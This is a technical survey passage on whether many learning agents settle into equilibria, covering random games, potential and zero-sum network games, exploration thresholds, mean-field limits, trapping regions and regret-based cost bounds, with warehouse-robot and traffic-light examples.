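Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) reached a far more encouraging result in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*. They consider games without ties and use only each agent's ranking of its options, not the strength of its preferences. They draw an arrow from each combination of actions to every combination that one agent could reach by switching to its best response. A pure equilibrium is a combination that no arrow leaves.

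Pure equilibria are fairly common in randomly drawn games. If n agents have k actions each, a given combination of actions is an equilibrium with probability 1/kⁿ, because each agent must be playing its best action given what the others play. There are kⁿ combinations, so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average. In large games, about 37% have none, 37% have one and 26% have more.

Johnston and colleagues study the best-response dynamic with inertia. In every round, each agent independently switches to its best response to the last round with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeats its action. They prove that this rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1, from any starting point, in all but a small share of the games that have one. If the number of actions is fixed, that share shrinks exponentially as agents are added. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule this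 simple can succeed in every game that has a pure equilibrium.

The proof is about whether paths of arrows connect the combinations. With 30 agents and two actions each, about 15 agents would like to switch at a typical combination, so about 15 arrows lead out of it and 15 lead in. Paths branch so widely from typical combinations that almost all of them can reach one another. Johnston and colleagues then show that the unusual combinations also connect to this large group. These include the equilibria, which have arrows leading in from every side. In almost every game with a pure equilibrium, a path therefore runs from every non-equilibrium combination to every equilibrium. Random timing gives the agents some chance of following each path, so they eventually reach an equilibrium.

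Loops are still common in these games. If we fix the actions of all but two agents, those two have a loop with probability at least 1/8, and a large game has many such pairs and many ways to fix the other agents' actions. Unlike in the two-agent case, some other agent usually has an incentive to change its action while the two are in the loop, and that change can break the loop.

The theorem requires the number of agents to be large compared with the number of actions. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) covers the remaining cases. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share in which every equilibrium is reachable from everywhere tends to zero for two agents as the number of actions grows, to about 98.7% for three, and to about 99.998% for four. As the number of agents grows, the share tends to 100% however many actions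 they have.

Working backwards from an equilibrium shows why the third agent makes such a difference. A line is a set of combinations that differ only in one agent's action, and all the arrows along it point to that agent's best response. With many actions, each line leading towards the equilibrium has on average n − 1 further lines leading into it. With two agents that average is one, so this random branching process always dies out, and only a tiny part of the game leads to the equilibrium. With three agents the average is two, and the process starting from any one line dies out with probability 0.2. Three lines lead into the equilibrium, and the branches from all three die out less than 1% of the time.

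In some of the 1.3% of three-agent games that don't meet the condition, one equilibrium is hard to reach but another is easy, so the rule still reaches an equilibrium. From the theorem's probabilities, I calculate that the rule itself fails in only about 0.5% of three-agent games.

### Why the two results differ

Both results can be true of the same game because they concern different learning rules. Q-learning agents all adjust their strategies continuously, and their current strategies fully determine each adjustment. Agents using the best-response rule switch actions at random times, and the result for them depends on this random timing.

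*Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang et al., 2021) compares agents that take turns in a fixed order with agents that move in a random order. With more than two agents, random order leads to a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one, while fixed order does so in almost none. If each agent has two actions, the success rate under fixed order eventually falls by about 30% with each added agent. In one example, three agents moving in a fixed order cycle through the same four combinations of actions forever, although a random order would eventually take them to the equilibrium. Like fixed-order play, the Q-learning equation is deterministic, which may partly explain why its agents get trapped.

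An operator could apply this by having agents update at random times instead of in a fixed order. Random errors in the rewards would not have the same effect, and Sanders and colleagues expect them to make irregular behaviour more common. Random timing helps agents leave a loop but can't move them away from an equilibrium, since no agent there would gain by switching. Noisy rewards continue to disturb agents after they reach an equilibrium.

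The disagreement largely disappears with two agents. Heinrich and colleagues show that the order of moves makes no difference in this case, and that best responses reach a pure equilibrium with a probability of about √(π/k) when the number of actions, k, is large. With 50 actions, this probability is about 25%, so simple best responses also usually fail to reach one.

The encouraging theorems also do not cover games without a pure equilibrium. Such games make up 37% of games with unrelated payoffs and can make up nearly all competitive games. A random zero-sum game with two agents and k actions each has a pure equilibrium with probability (k!)²/(2k − 1)!, which is about one in 9,200 when k = 10.

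The theorems also do not limit how long the search takes, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge, and it can be as impractical as Hart and Mas-Colell's random search. Suppose that n agents with two actions each move one at a time. When one agent moves, a newly visited combination is an equilibrium only if the other n − 1 agents are also playing their better actions, which has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Thirty agents would need to visit about 500 million combinations.

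Finally, the designer can't choose which equilibrium the agents reach. About 42% of large random games with a pure equilibrium have more than one, and the agents can get to any of them from almost any starting point, so the outcome depends on chance.

### Do random payoffs resemble designed systems?

Pangallo and colleagues defend the use of random games as a baseline and compare it with Robert May's work in the 1970s, which showed that large ecosystems with random interactions tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they must differ from random ones in some important way, and ecologists are still working out how. Systems of learning agents could also differ from random games, since operators are likely to repair or withdraw those that behave erratically. But Pangallo and colleagues point out that, unlike with ecosystems, nobody knows whether markets, auctions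 and internet traffic are stable.

The least realistic assumption is that payoffs for different combinations of actions are independent. In a fully random game, if one robot changes aisle, every other robot's payoff changes to a new random number. In a real warehouse, the change mainly affects nearby robots, and in a predictable direction. Chan and colleagues expect their results to hold for many payoff distributions other than the normal one, but the results would still assume that payoffs are independent.

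Designers also choose games that random draws almost never produce. In a potential game, a single quantity rises whenever any agent improves its own payoff, so agents that improve one at a time can't cycle. Many learning rules are known to reach equilibrium in such games. Johnston and colleagues prove that, among random games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are potential games falls to zero faster than exponentially as agents are added. A designer who can build a potential game has a much stronger guarantee than any of these statistics provide.

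The same rarity limits where the encouraging theorem applies. Johnston and colleagues show that the theorem carries over to any class that contains at least a fixed share of the games with a pure equilibrium, however many agents are added. It doesn't automatically carry over to a class whose share shrinks to zero, and most games that can be described with a short set of rules belong to such classes.

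The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game is some evidence that structure alone isn't enough to make learning stable. Its payoffs come from pairwise games, so tens of thousands of numbers can specify them for 100 agents, instead of a table with 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, yet learning is unstable at low exploration. But every agent in that game interacts with every other, and the exploration threshold rises with the number of opponents. An agent in a real system may have only a few neighbours, however large the system becomes.

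## Proofs that large populations settle under stated conditions

Some games, unlike random games, have payoffs that help agents settle, and researchers have proved that learning converges in them for any number of agents. In other games, convergence depends on how much the agents explore and how strongly they affect one another.

### Games with a shared potential

A potential game has a single function of the joint strategy, called the potential, that changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its strategy. Suppose ten robots each choose one of two aisles, and a robot's delay in minutes equals the number of robots in its aisle, including itself. Number the robots in each aisle from 1 upwards and add up all the numbers. With seven robots in one aisle and three in the other, the total is 28 + 6 = 34. If a robot moves to the emptier aisle, its delay falls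 from 7 to 4, and the total also falls by 3, to 31. The negative of this total is therefore a potential, and it rises whenever a robot moves to shorten its own delay.

Exploring agents raise a slightly different function, Φ. It adds T times the randomness of each agent's strategy, measured by $-\sum_i x_i\ln x_i$, to the potential. Let $g_{ki} = r_{ki} - T\ln x_{ki}$ be agent k's reward from action i adjusted for exploration, and let $\bar g_k$ be its average under the agent's strategy. The Q-learning equation then gives

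$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \sum_k\sum_i x_{ki}\,(g_{ki}-\bar g_k)^2$$

The right-hand side is never negative and is zero only when every agent is at rest. The strategies can't cycle, because a cycle would have to return Φ to an earlier, lower value. This argument works for any number of agents.

A proof that the robots settle doesn't establish which resting point they reach. With ten robots and no exploration, each of the 252 ways to put five robots in each aisle is an equilibrium. A short calculation shows that, for any number of robots, only one quantal response equilibrium (QRE) remains once the exploration level T exceeds 0.5. Every robot then chooses between the aisles with equal probability, and the average delay for ten robots is 5.5 minutes instead of 5.

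Hussain and colleagues (2023) prove that the QRE is unique at any positive exploration rate if the potential is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards in any direction. They acknowledge that many potentials are not concave. The condition is very demanding for agents with a finite list of actions, because the potential is then linear in each agent's own strategy. It can therefore be concave only if other agents' choices never affect how much better one action is than another.

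### Competition on a network

Any positive amount of exploration also makes agents settle in a zero-sum network, where each agent uses the same strategy in a two-agent game with each neighbour. Leonardos and colleagues prove this with the divergence D that they used for two agents, measured between a QRE p and the current strategies x. In any game where all agents explore at rate T,

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \sum_k (x_k-p_k)\cdot\big(r_k(x)-r_k(p)\big) - T\sum_k (x_k-p_k)\cdot(\ln x_k-\ln p_k)$$

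Here $r_k(x)$ lists the rewards of agent k's actions, and the dot multiplies two lists action by action and adds the results. The first sum is positive if the actions that agents have moved towards have become more rewarding, which encourages them to move further from p. The second sum is positive everywhere except at p, so exploration always pulls the agents back towards p.

In a zero-sum network, the first sum is zero because it expands into a combination of the total payoffs at x, at p and at their midpoint, all of which are zero. D therefore falls at least as fast as $e^{-Tt}$, however many agents the network has.

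The number of agents affects only the starting value of D. If each agent has two actions and begins by playing them equally often, D starts at no more than 0.69 per agent. With T = 0.1, ten agents need at most 65 units of time to reduce D to 0.01, and a thousand agents need at most 111.

All the agents have to explore for the outcome to be consistent. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a chain of seven agents, each of which was rewarded for matching the next agent and differing from the one before. This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Without exploration, the even-numbered agents ended up with different strategies in each of 100 runs. When only the first three agents explored, the outcomes for the fourth and sixth still varied between runs. When all seven explored, every run ended at the same point.

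*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends this approach to games with a fixed number of steps and a changing state. It defines a unique QRE for the last step, uses the resulting payoffs to define one for the step before, and continues back to the first step.

The proof for a single repeated game uses the continuous equation, and the number of neighbours matters again when agents learn in steps. Suppose that 50 agents want to match their opponents in matching pennies and 50 want to differ. Extending the earlier calculation for two agents shows that they return to half-and-half play after a small deviation only if the learning rate is below

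$$\frac{2T^2}{T^2+\lambda^2}$$

where λ is 1 for a single pair, 2 if the two kinds of agent alternate around a ring, and 50 if every agent of one kind plays every agent of the other. With T = 0.5, the limits are 0.4, 0.12 and 0.0002. A large, densely connected system may therefore have to learn very slowly, even in a game where the continuous equation always converges.

### Enough exploration for any game

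In other games the first sum can be positive, but enough exploration will outweigh it. In their 2023 paper, Hussain and colleagues define the influence bound δ as the most that one agent's change of action can alter another agent's reward from any given action. They prove that learning in any game with N agents converges to a single QRE from every start at which all actions have some probability, provided that every agent's exploration rate satisfies

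$$T > \delta(N-1)$$

This condition comes from bounding the two sums. Let $d_k$ be the total absolute difference between agent k's current probabilities and its probabilities at p. The first sum is at most δ times the sum of $d_k d_l$ over all ordered pairs of different agents, which is at most $\delta(N-1)\sum_k d_k^2$. The second sum is at least $\sum_k d_k^2$. If T exceeds δ(N − 1), T times the second sum is therefore larger than the first sum everywhere except at p, so exploration brings D down to zero. p is the only QRE, because learning that started at another one would have to both stay there and move to p.

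The condition is sufficient but can require far more exploration than the agents need. In the aisle game, one robot's move changes another's delay by at most one minute, so δ = 1 and the condition requires T above 9 for ten robots. The true threshold for a single QRE is T = 0.5.

This much exploration also keeps agents from responding strongly to one another. If T exceeds δ(N − 1), the other agents' behaviour can change an agent's long-run odds between two actions by a factor of at most about 7.4. A designer who relies on this theorem in a large group therefore gets a predictable system partly by limiting how much the agents respond to each other.

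Monotone games, which include zero-sum networks, need much less exploration. Hussain and colleagues prove that any positive exploration rate is enough in these games. A game is monotone if the first sum is never positive, whichever two joint strategies replace x and p. Roughly, this means that actions don't become more rewarding overall as agents move towards them.

### Counting neighbours instead of agents

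The general condition allows for every agent to affect every other. In 2024, Hussain and colleagues obtained better conditions for network games, without requiring the payoffs to add up to zero. Learning converges to a single QRE if any one of the following holds for every agent k:

1. $T_k > \delta_k n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of neighbours agent k has and $\delta_k$ is the most that one neighbour can change its reward from an action.
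2. $T_k > \tfrac12\sigma_I\lVert G\rVert_\infty$, where $\lVert G\rVert_\infty$ is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has.
3. $T_k > \tfrac12\sigma_I\lVert G\rVert_2$, if every pair of neighbours plays the same game. G is a table with a 1 for each connected pair and a 0 for every other pair, and $\lVert G\rVert_2$ is the most that multiplying by G can stretch a list of numbers, treated as a vector.

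The intensity of identical interests, σ_I, measures how much neighbours gain and lose together. Adding two neighbours' payoff tables cell by cell gives a combined table for that pair, and σ_I is the largest factor by which any pair's combined table can stretch a vector. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, the combined tables contain only zeros, so σ_I = 0 and any positive exploration is enough. If two neighbours each get 0.5 for choosing the same side of a coin and nothing otherwise, σ_I = 1.

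With σ_I = 1, the last two conditions require these exploration rates for 100 agents:

| Network | Most neighbours | T must exceed, for any mix of games | T must exceed, if all pairs play the same game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Star, with one agent in the centre | 99 | 49.5 | about 5 |
| All connected | 99 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

The ring's threshold would still be 1 with a million agents. In the coin game, the exact threshold for a single QRE on every network is half the value in the last column. The conditions are therefore too strict by a factor of two in that game, but the exact threshold also grows with the number of connections.

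The condition based on $\delta_k$ also allows each agent to have its own exploration rate. In a star with $\delta_k = 1$, the central agent needs a rate above 99, while each of the others needs only a rate above 1. A warehouse operator could therefore make a robot that serves every aisle less responsive to its rewards and leave the other robots almost free to follow theirs.

These comparisons assume that each pairwise game has the same stakes however many neighbours an agent has. If agents received the average of their pairwise payoffs instead of the sum, the threshold would be 0.5 both on the ring and when all agents are connected. Summing is more realistic for collisions, where each extra robot adds a new risk. Averaging may suit an agent that meets one randomly chosen neighbour at a time.

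In simulations too, how agents were connected mattered more than how many there were. Hussain and colleagues tested variants of rock-paper-scissors on all three networks and looked for the lowest exploration rate at which learning settled from ten starting points. As they added agents, this rate stayed the same on the ring, rose in proportion to the number of agents when all were connected, and rose more slowly on the star. It was also lower in a nearly zero-sum game, with σ_I of at most 0.05, than in one with σ_I = 2.

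Hussain and Belardinelli found the same pattern in randomly drawn competitive games. They assumed that every agent has the same number of neighbours and derived a stability condition that is exact in the limit of many actions. The condition depends on the number of neighbours per agent but not on the total number of agents. In simulations with 50 actions per agent, the stability boundary had the predicted shape, though learning seemed to need somewhat more exploration than predicted. Hussain and Belardinelli attribute this to slow runs that had not converged after 75,000 steps. The growing instability that Sanders and colleagues found therefore depends on agents gaining new opponents as the group grows.

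In real networks the number of connections often varies between agents. Leonte and colleagues simulated networks in which each pair of agents was connected with a fixed probability. The exploration threshold stayed low in sparse networks even with many agents, but was much higher in dense ones. With a fixed probability, however, the number of neighbours grows with the population. At 5%, an agent has about five neighbours in a group of 100 and about 50 in a group of 1,000. To keep the guarantee as a system expands, an operator should therefore limit the number of connections per agent rather than the share of possible connections.

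### What exploration costs

Exploring agents settle at a QRE, where some of them could usually gain by deviating. Hussain and colleagues proved that this gain is at most T times a factor that depends on the agent's strategy. The factor is never more than 0.28 for an agent with two actions, 1.10 with ten or 2.13 with fifty. An agent with two actions can therefore gain at most 0.28 by deviating at T = 1, and at most 13.8 at T = 49.5. The second limit may be too large to be useful, although an agent with 99 neighbours also has more to gain in total.

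Agents can do badly even when they have little to gain by deviating. In the coin game, once exploration is high enough that there is only one QRE, every agent shows heads half the time. No agent can gain by deviating alone, but they earn half what they would if they all chose heads. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, by contrast, each agent cooperates 41% of the time and could gain 0.58 per round by always defecting, yet both earn 2.07, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

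A designer who wants agents to have little reason to deviate can start with enough exploration for a guarantee and then reduce it. The scheme that Hussain and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Choose exploration rates that meet one of the three conditions, and let the agents settle.
2. Calculate each agent's possible gain from deviating, and slightly lower the exploration rate of the agent with the largest gain.
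3. Let the agents learn again, and check whether their strategies vary by more than a small tolerance over a final stretch of rounds.
4. If they have settled, repeat from step 2. If not, stop and use the last strategies that passed the check.

In tests on 500 random games, each with 15 two-action agents arranged in a ring, this method brought the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium. It requires a central operator who can see every agent's strategy and set every agent's exploration rate. The original guarantee also stops holding once the rates fall below the proven threshold. Below that threshold, the evidence for stability is that strategies barely change for a finite period, which can also happen when learning is chaotic. Other resting points may also appear, so a disturbance could move the agents to a different one.

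Zero-sum networks don't have this problem, because the guarantee holds at every positive exploration rate. Leonardos and colleagues point out that gradually lowering the rates in these networks also selects a single Nash equilibrium from what may be many.

Some guarantees remain when exploration is too low for convergence. Aamal Hussain (2024), in a doctoral thesis with the same title as the 2023 paper, shows that learning in a network game still ends up within a distance of a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) that depends on the payoffs, the exploration rates and the network's connections. In a competitive network that is not quite zero-sum, the strategies end up near the single QRE of a similar zero-sum network. A designer could guarantee roughly how the agents will behave without knowing whether they settle, but the region around the equilibrium may be too large to rule out harmful behaviour.

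### Learning from noisy rewards

The proofs so far use expected rewards, but real rewards vary by chance. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this noise persists. It begins with two zero-sum games in which each of two agents chooses a number and gradually changes it in whichever direction raises its payoff. In one game, the first agent pays the second the product of their numbers. In the other, each agent pays the other half the square of its own number. The only equilibrium in both games is for both agents to choose zero.

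Without noise, the agents circle the equilibrium forever in the product game and go straight to it in the squares game. With noise of strength σ, the average squared distance from equilibrium keeps growing by 2σ² per unit of time in the product game, but levels off at σ² in the squares game. If σ = 0.1, agents in the squares game will, in the long run, spend about 98% of the time within 0.2 of the equilibrium.

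They still leave that area infinitely often and eventually return arbitrarily close to wherever they started, but such returns can be extremely rare. With σ = 0.1, the agents spend a fraction $e^{-100}$ of their time at a distance of 1 or more, so nobody would ever see them return to a start that far away.

The squares game is strongly monotone, which means that the first sum in the equation for D is always below zero by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between the two joint strategies. Lotidis and colleagues prove that play in every such game concentrates near the equilibrium, as long as the equilibrium is not at the edge of the allowed choices. The share of time spent within a distance r of it is at least

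$$1 - \frac{r_\sigma^2}{r^2}$$

where $r_\sigma$ depends on the noise and the game. For example, agents spend at least 99% of the time within ten times $r_\sigma$. When agents learn in steps, a lower learning rate makes $r_\sigma$ smaller but lengthens the time they may need to get near the equilibrium.

The product game and matching pennies without exploration belong to the opposite class, in which the first sum is always zero. Noise in these games pushes the agents away from equilibrium on average, and the average time they take to get closer again is infinite.

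Exploration should help here, because it pulls agents back in the same way as the payoffs of a strongly monotone game. But the theorem doesn't directly cover Q-learning, because it assumes that payoffs change smoothly, while the pull of exploration grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. A rough calculation near the equilibrium of matching pennies gives a typical distance from it of σ/√T. With σ = 0.05, this is 0.16 at T = 0.1. At T = 0.01 it is 0.5, the furthest a probability can be from one half, so exploration is too weak to counter the noise. A designer who lowers T to approach a Nash equilibrium may therefore get strategies that spend less time near it.

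Under these results, agents can still move far from equilibrium, but they spend only a limited share of their time there. That may be enough for a delivery service that cares about average delays, but not for a system in which a single such departure could cause a serious accident.

Many agents also have less information than these models assume, since they see only the reward of the action they took. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) points out that for Q-learners with no other information, researchers had proved convergence to Nash equilibria only in two-agent games that are zero-sum or in which the agents share the same interests. One way around this is for all the agents to hold their strategies fixed during shared exploration phases, so that each can measure its rewards accurately before any of them changes strategy,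 but companies that run competing agents would have to agree on a timetable for these phases.

### Replacing individuals with fractions

A mean-field game describes a very large population by the fraction of agents in each state. It requires that all agents face the same rules and that others affect each agent only through how many are in each state. At an equilibrium, the strategy everyone uses is a best response to how the population changes over time when everyone uses it. A designer can then study one typical agent and these fractions instead of thousands of separate learners.

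If each agent's influence shrinks as the population grows, the exploration needed for convergence may not grow. Suppose a robot's delay equals the fraction of robots in its aisle instead of the number. One robot's move then changes another's delay by 1/N, so δ(N − 1) is below 1 for any number of robots. The general condition therefore guarantees a single QRE at T = 1, even though every robot affects every other.

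A finite population won't match the fractions exactly. If 100 robots each toss a coin to choose an aisle, the share in one aisle typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points. With 10,000 robots, the difference is half a point. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, calculate how much an agent could gain by deviating when a finite group uses the mean-field equilibrium strategy. Over H steps, the gain is at most of order

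$$\frac{H^2(1-L^H)}{(1-L)\sqrt{N}}$$

where L is the most that one step can multiply a difference between two population distributions. If L is below 1, early differences fade. If L is above 1, they can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and even a huge population may soon stop behaving like the mean-field model.

Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which the mean-field prediction fails for finite populations. Each agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability, and the rules magnify any imbalance between the sides. The mean-field model predicts an even split at every second step, but a finite population almost always starts with a small imbalance, which grows about fivefold every two steps. By that estimate, a million agents depart substantially from the prediction within about nine steps, and eventually all of them gather on one side. The mean-field strategy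 works over $H$ steps only if the number of agents is at least of order $2^H$, which is about a billion for 30 steps.

Games with no fixed end have a similar problem if agents care about the distant future. When the population's dynamics don't magnify differences, the error still shrinks like 1/√N. Yardim and colleagues prove that when the dynamics do magnify differences, the error in some games shrinks no faster than $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$, where γ is the factor by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. With γ = 0.99, this expression falls by only about 18% as the population grows from one agent to a million.

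Even an accurate mean-field model may be hard to solve. Yardim and colleagues review the conditions under which learning methods are known to reach equilibrium:

- In games with a fixed number of steps, some methods converge if the rewards are monotone and the crowd doesn't affect how agents move between states. Monotone rewards typically mean that crowded choices become less attractive.
- In games with no fixed end, many proofs require the population's dynamics to shrink differences. They also add a term to the rewards that encourages randomness, much as exploration does, which moves the result away from the exact equilibrium.
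- Some methods converge in games with a concave potential, which is a less demanding condition here than it is for a finite number of agents.

Yardim and colleagues prove that, without such conditions, both types of mean-field game can be as hard to solve as general-sum games with many agents. In games with no fixed end, even finding a stable distribution of the population under one fixed strategy can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Averaging over a large population therefore avoids the need to follow individuals without removing the difficulties that the impossibility proofs describe.

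### When agents differ

Real populations include agents from different companies, with different histories and goals, but the differences in history may fade. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) reports that differences between agents in networks of populations vanish as the agents learn, and that play converges to equilibria. A simple case shows how this can happen. If two Q-learning agents have the same learning rate α and receive the same rewards, each round multiplies the difference between their scores by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, about 1% of the original difference is left after 44 rounds.

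Differences in the agents' goals or in how much they explore do not fade in this way. Two agents with the same scores but different values of T will keep playing different strategies. A designer can divide the population into types and track the fractions within each type, but the averages are then less reliable. If 10,000 agents belong to 100 equally common types, each type has 100 members, and its fractions vary as much as those of a population of 100. If every agent is different, there are no groups to average over. The network conditions still apply, since they allow each agent to have its own payoffs and exploration rate.

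The argument can also fail when agents are too similar, because the 1/√N error depends on agents making their random choices independently, given the current state of the population. If 10,000 copies of a program respond to the same random signal, they may all enter the same aisle at once. The share of robots in that aisle then varies as much as it would with a single robot, and adding more copies doesn't reduce the error.

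## Guarantees that do not require learning to settle

In many systems, convergence can't be guaranteed, either because the agents explore too little or because nobody knows the payoffs well enough to check the conditions for it. A designer can still try to prove a weaker guarantee, such as that learning never leaves a certain set of strategies, or that total losses stay below some bound as long as the agents have small regret. The designer can also pay the agents so that they end up at a chosen equilibrium.

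### Sets that learning cannot leave

*Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions* (Czechowski and Oliehoek, 2023) applies trapping regions, an idea from dynamical systems theory, to learning agents. Let x be the agents' joint strategy and F(x) the direction and speed in which their learning rules move it. Each round changes x to x + γF(x), where γ is the step size. A closed and bounded set of joint strategies is a trapping region if this update takes every point in the set to a point strictly inside it. Agents that start in the set therefore never leave it, even if they cycle or become chaotic. No general method can determine whether learning will ever reach a forbidden set, but a designer can rule this out by finding a trapping region that contains the starting point and excludes the forbidden set. This requires checking only one step from each point in the region.

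If the steps are small and F is continuous, the designer only has to check the boundary. Suppose the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each strategy parameter. Let m be the slowest speed at which learning moves inwards anywhere on the faces of the box, and let L limit how fast F can change from point to point. Learning then still moves away from a face at any point within a distance m/L of it. Agents heading towards a face must be further away than that, so they can't cross it in one step if the step is shorter than m/L. If V is the greatest speed of any parameter inside the box, this gives the condition

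$$\gamma < \frac{m}{L\,V}$$

Matching pennies with exploration is a simple case. Let x and y be the two agents' probabilities of heads, and take the box in which both stay between 0.1 and 0.9. The learning equation raises or lowers x according to the sign of

$$4y - 2 - T\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

On the face x = 0.9, y is at most 0.9, so the payoff part 4y − 2 is at most 1.6. The exploration part is −T ln 9. Learning therefore moves inwards on the whole face if T exceeds 1.6/ln 9, or about 0.73. The other three faces give the same condition by symmetry. With T = 1, the formula allows step sizes up to about 0.04. This limit is much stricter than necessary here, since a direct calculation shows that the box traps the agents at any step size below 1.

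The condition on x = 0.9 depends on the first agent's payoffs, its exploration rate and the range allowed to the second agent, but not on how the second agent learns. In a system with several owners, each owner can therefore check its own agent's faces, as long as the other owners do the same.

The shape of the region matters too. At T = 0.1, a square box centred on half and half is a trapping region only if it allows probabilities as low as about two in a billion, so it barely limits the agents. But exploration always raises the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) until both agents play half and half, so the set where this product is at least 0.0081 is a trapping region of the continuous equation at any positive T. That set contains the whole box from 0.1 to 0.9, so the probabilities of agents that start in the box always stay between 0.034 and 0.966. In most games nobody knows of such a product, so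 designers have to rely on boxes.

More neighbours make it harder for an agent to stay inside a box. If an agent plays matching pennies against n neighbours and adds up the payoffs, the neighbours together can push it outwards n times as hard, and the condition becomes T > 1.6n/ln 9. With ten neighbours, T must exceed about 7.3. As with convergence on networks, the condition depends on the number of neighbours, not the total number of agents.

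### Checking the faces by computer

Most learning rules are too complicated to check by hand, so Czechowski and Oliehoek give an algorithm for cases in which F and L are known. It works on one piece of a face at a time:

1. Calculate F at the centre of the piece. If learning doesn't move inwards there, the box is not a trapping region.
2. If the inward speed at the centre is greater than L times half the diameter of the piece, learning moves inwards on the whole piece, because F can't change enough to reverse direction.
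3. Otherwise, cut the piece in half along its longest side and check both halves.

For matching pennies with T = 1 and L = 2.4, the algorithm needs nine pieces for each face. It uses smaller pieces near the corner where the other agent's play pushes outwards most strongly.

The result is a proof only if the computer's arithmetic is precise enough. Czechowski and Oliehoek test the algorithm on two agents that circle their only equilibrium without reaching it, and report finding several trapping regions around it. For one of these regions, the permitted step size is 10⁻¹⁷. A hand calculation shows that the inward speed at one corner of this region is exactly zero, so it narrowly fails the definition, and the algorithm seems to have accepted it because of a rounding error. A verifier should reject any region with such a small margin.

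If a designer can only observe F in a simulator, the algorithm can't bound how fast F changes. Czechowski and Oliehoek then test an evenly spaced grid of points on each face and accept the box if learning moves inwards at all of them. Learning could still escape between these points, so the test is a proof only if L is less than m/D, where m is now the slowest speed measured at any tested point and D is the greatest distance from any point on a face to the nearest tested one.

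### Four sets of traffic lights

Czechowski and Oliehoek apply the sampling method to a simulated road network with four intersections. Each intersection has a 60-second cycle and learns how many seconds of green to give one direction, with the rest going to the other. Its payoff falls as the total time vehicles spend on the roads leading into it rises. Giving one direction no green time would strand vehicles and pedestrians, so the designers want both directions to get at least 20 seconds. The candidate region is therefore the set where all four settings lie between 20 and 40 seconds.

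The researchers tested 125 points on each of the eight faces and found that learning moved inwards at every point. Four learning runs that started on the boundary also stayed inside. Testing the points took about half an hour on 32 processors, while 500 steps of a single learning run took about eight hours on one processor.

The test is good evidence that the region is safe, but it does not prove the researchers' conclusion that learning never leaves it. With five grid points in each direction, some points on a face are about 4.3 seconds from the nearest tested setting. The researchers had no formula for the rewards that would let them bound how much the learning direction could change over that distance.

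The computation needed for checking grows exponentially with the number of strategy parameters, because a face has only one dimension fewer than the whole space. The table shows what the traffic experiment's grid would require for more intersections if each point took the same time.

| Intersections | Points per face | Points in total | Time on 32 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 | 1,000 | half an hour |
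| 6 | 3,125 | 37,500 | 19 hours |
| 8 | 78,125 | 1.25 million | 26 days |
| 10 | about 2 million | 39 million | 2.2 years |

An agent with k actions has k − 1 parameters, so ten agents with three actions each have twenty. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest exploiting symmetry or the pattern of connections to reduce the work. Some games allow a much larger reduction. If two-action agents play separate games with their neighbours, each neighbour's worst case is at one end of its range. The designer can add up these worst cases one neighbour at a time, as in the matching pennies calculation, so the work grows only with the number of connections.

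Other verification methods face similar growth. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) presents a method that checks a simplified model of the agents' surroundings and then blocks any action the approved joint plan doesn't allow, even during learning. In the paper's test, agents collect flags while avoiding cameras. The full problem has about 15,000 states with one agent and 820 million with three, which is why the method needs the simplified model.

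Czechowski and Oliehoek propose that a road authority could approve the algorithms of automated road users in advance, by checking that they jointly form a suitable trapping region. Since each face of the region concerns only one agent's rule, the authority could publish a permitted range for each road user and test each company's algorithm against anything the others may do within their ranges. It would have to repeat the tests whenever a company changed its software or a new road user altered the payoffs. It would also have to account for random rewards, because if these can push strategies outwards by more than learning pulls them back, the agents will eventually leave the region.

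### What small regret guarantees about total cost

A trapping region limits the agents' strategies, but a designer may care more about the agents' total cost. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) shows that many upper bounds on this ratio also apply to agents that never reach an equilibrium, as long as their regret is small.

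Let C(s) be the total cost when the agents play the joint action s, and let s* be the cheapest joint action. Suppose each agent in turn considers switching alone to its part of s*, while the others keep playing s. A game is smooth if there are numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that the costs of these separate switches always satisfy

$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\,C(s^*) + \mu\,C(s)$$

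Here $s_{-i}$ lists the actions of all the agents except i. An agent with small regret pays, on average, little more than it would have by always playing its part of s*. Let r be the sum of all the agents' regrets per round. Adding up the agents' costs and using the inequality above gives

$$\text{average total cost} \le \frac{\lambda\,C(s^*) + r}{1-\mu}$$

In a congestion game, agents choose routes or other shared resources, and each resource costs more as more agents use it. Roughgarden shows that if these costs rise linearly, the game satisfies the smoothness condition with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. As the agents' average regret approaches zero, the upper bound on their average total cost therefore approaches 2.5 times the minimum, for any number of agents and any network.

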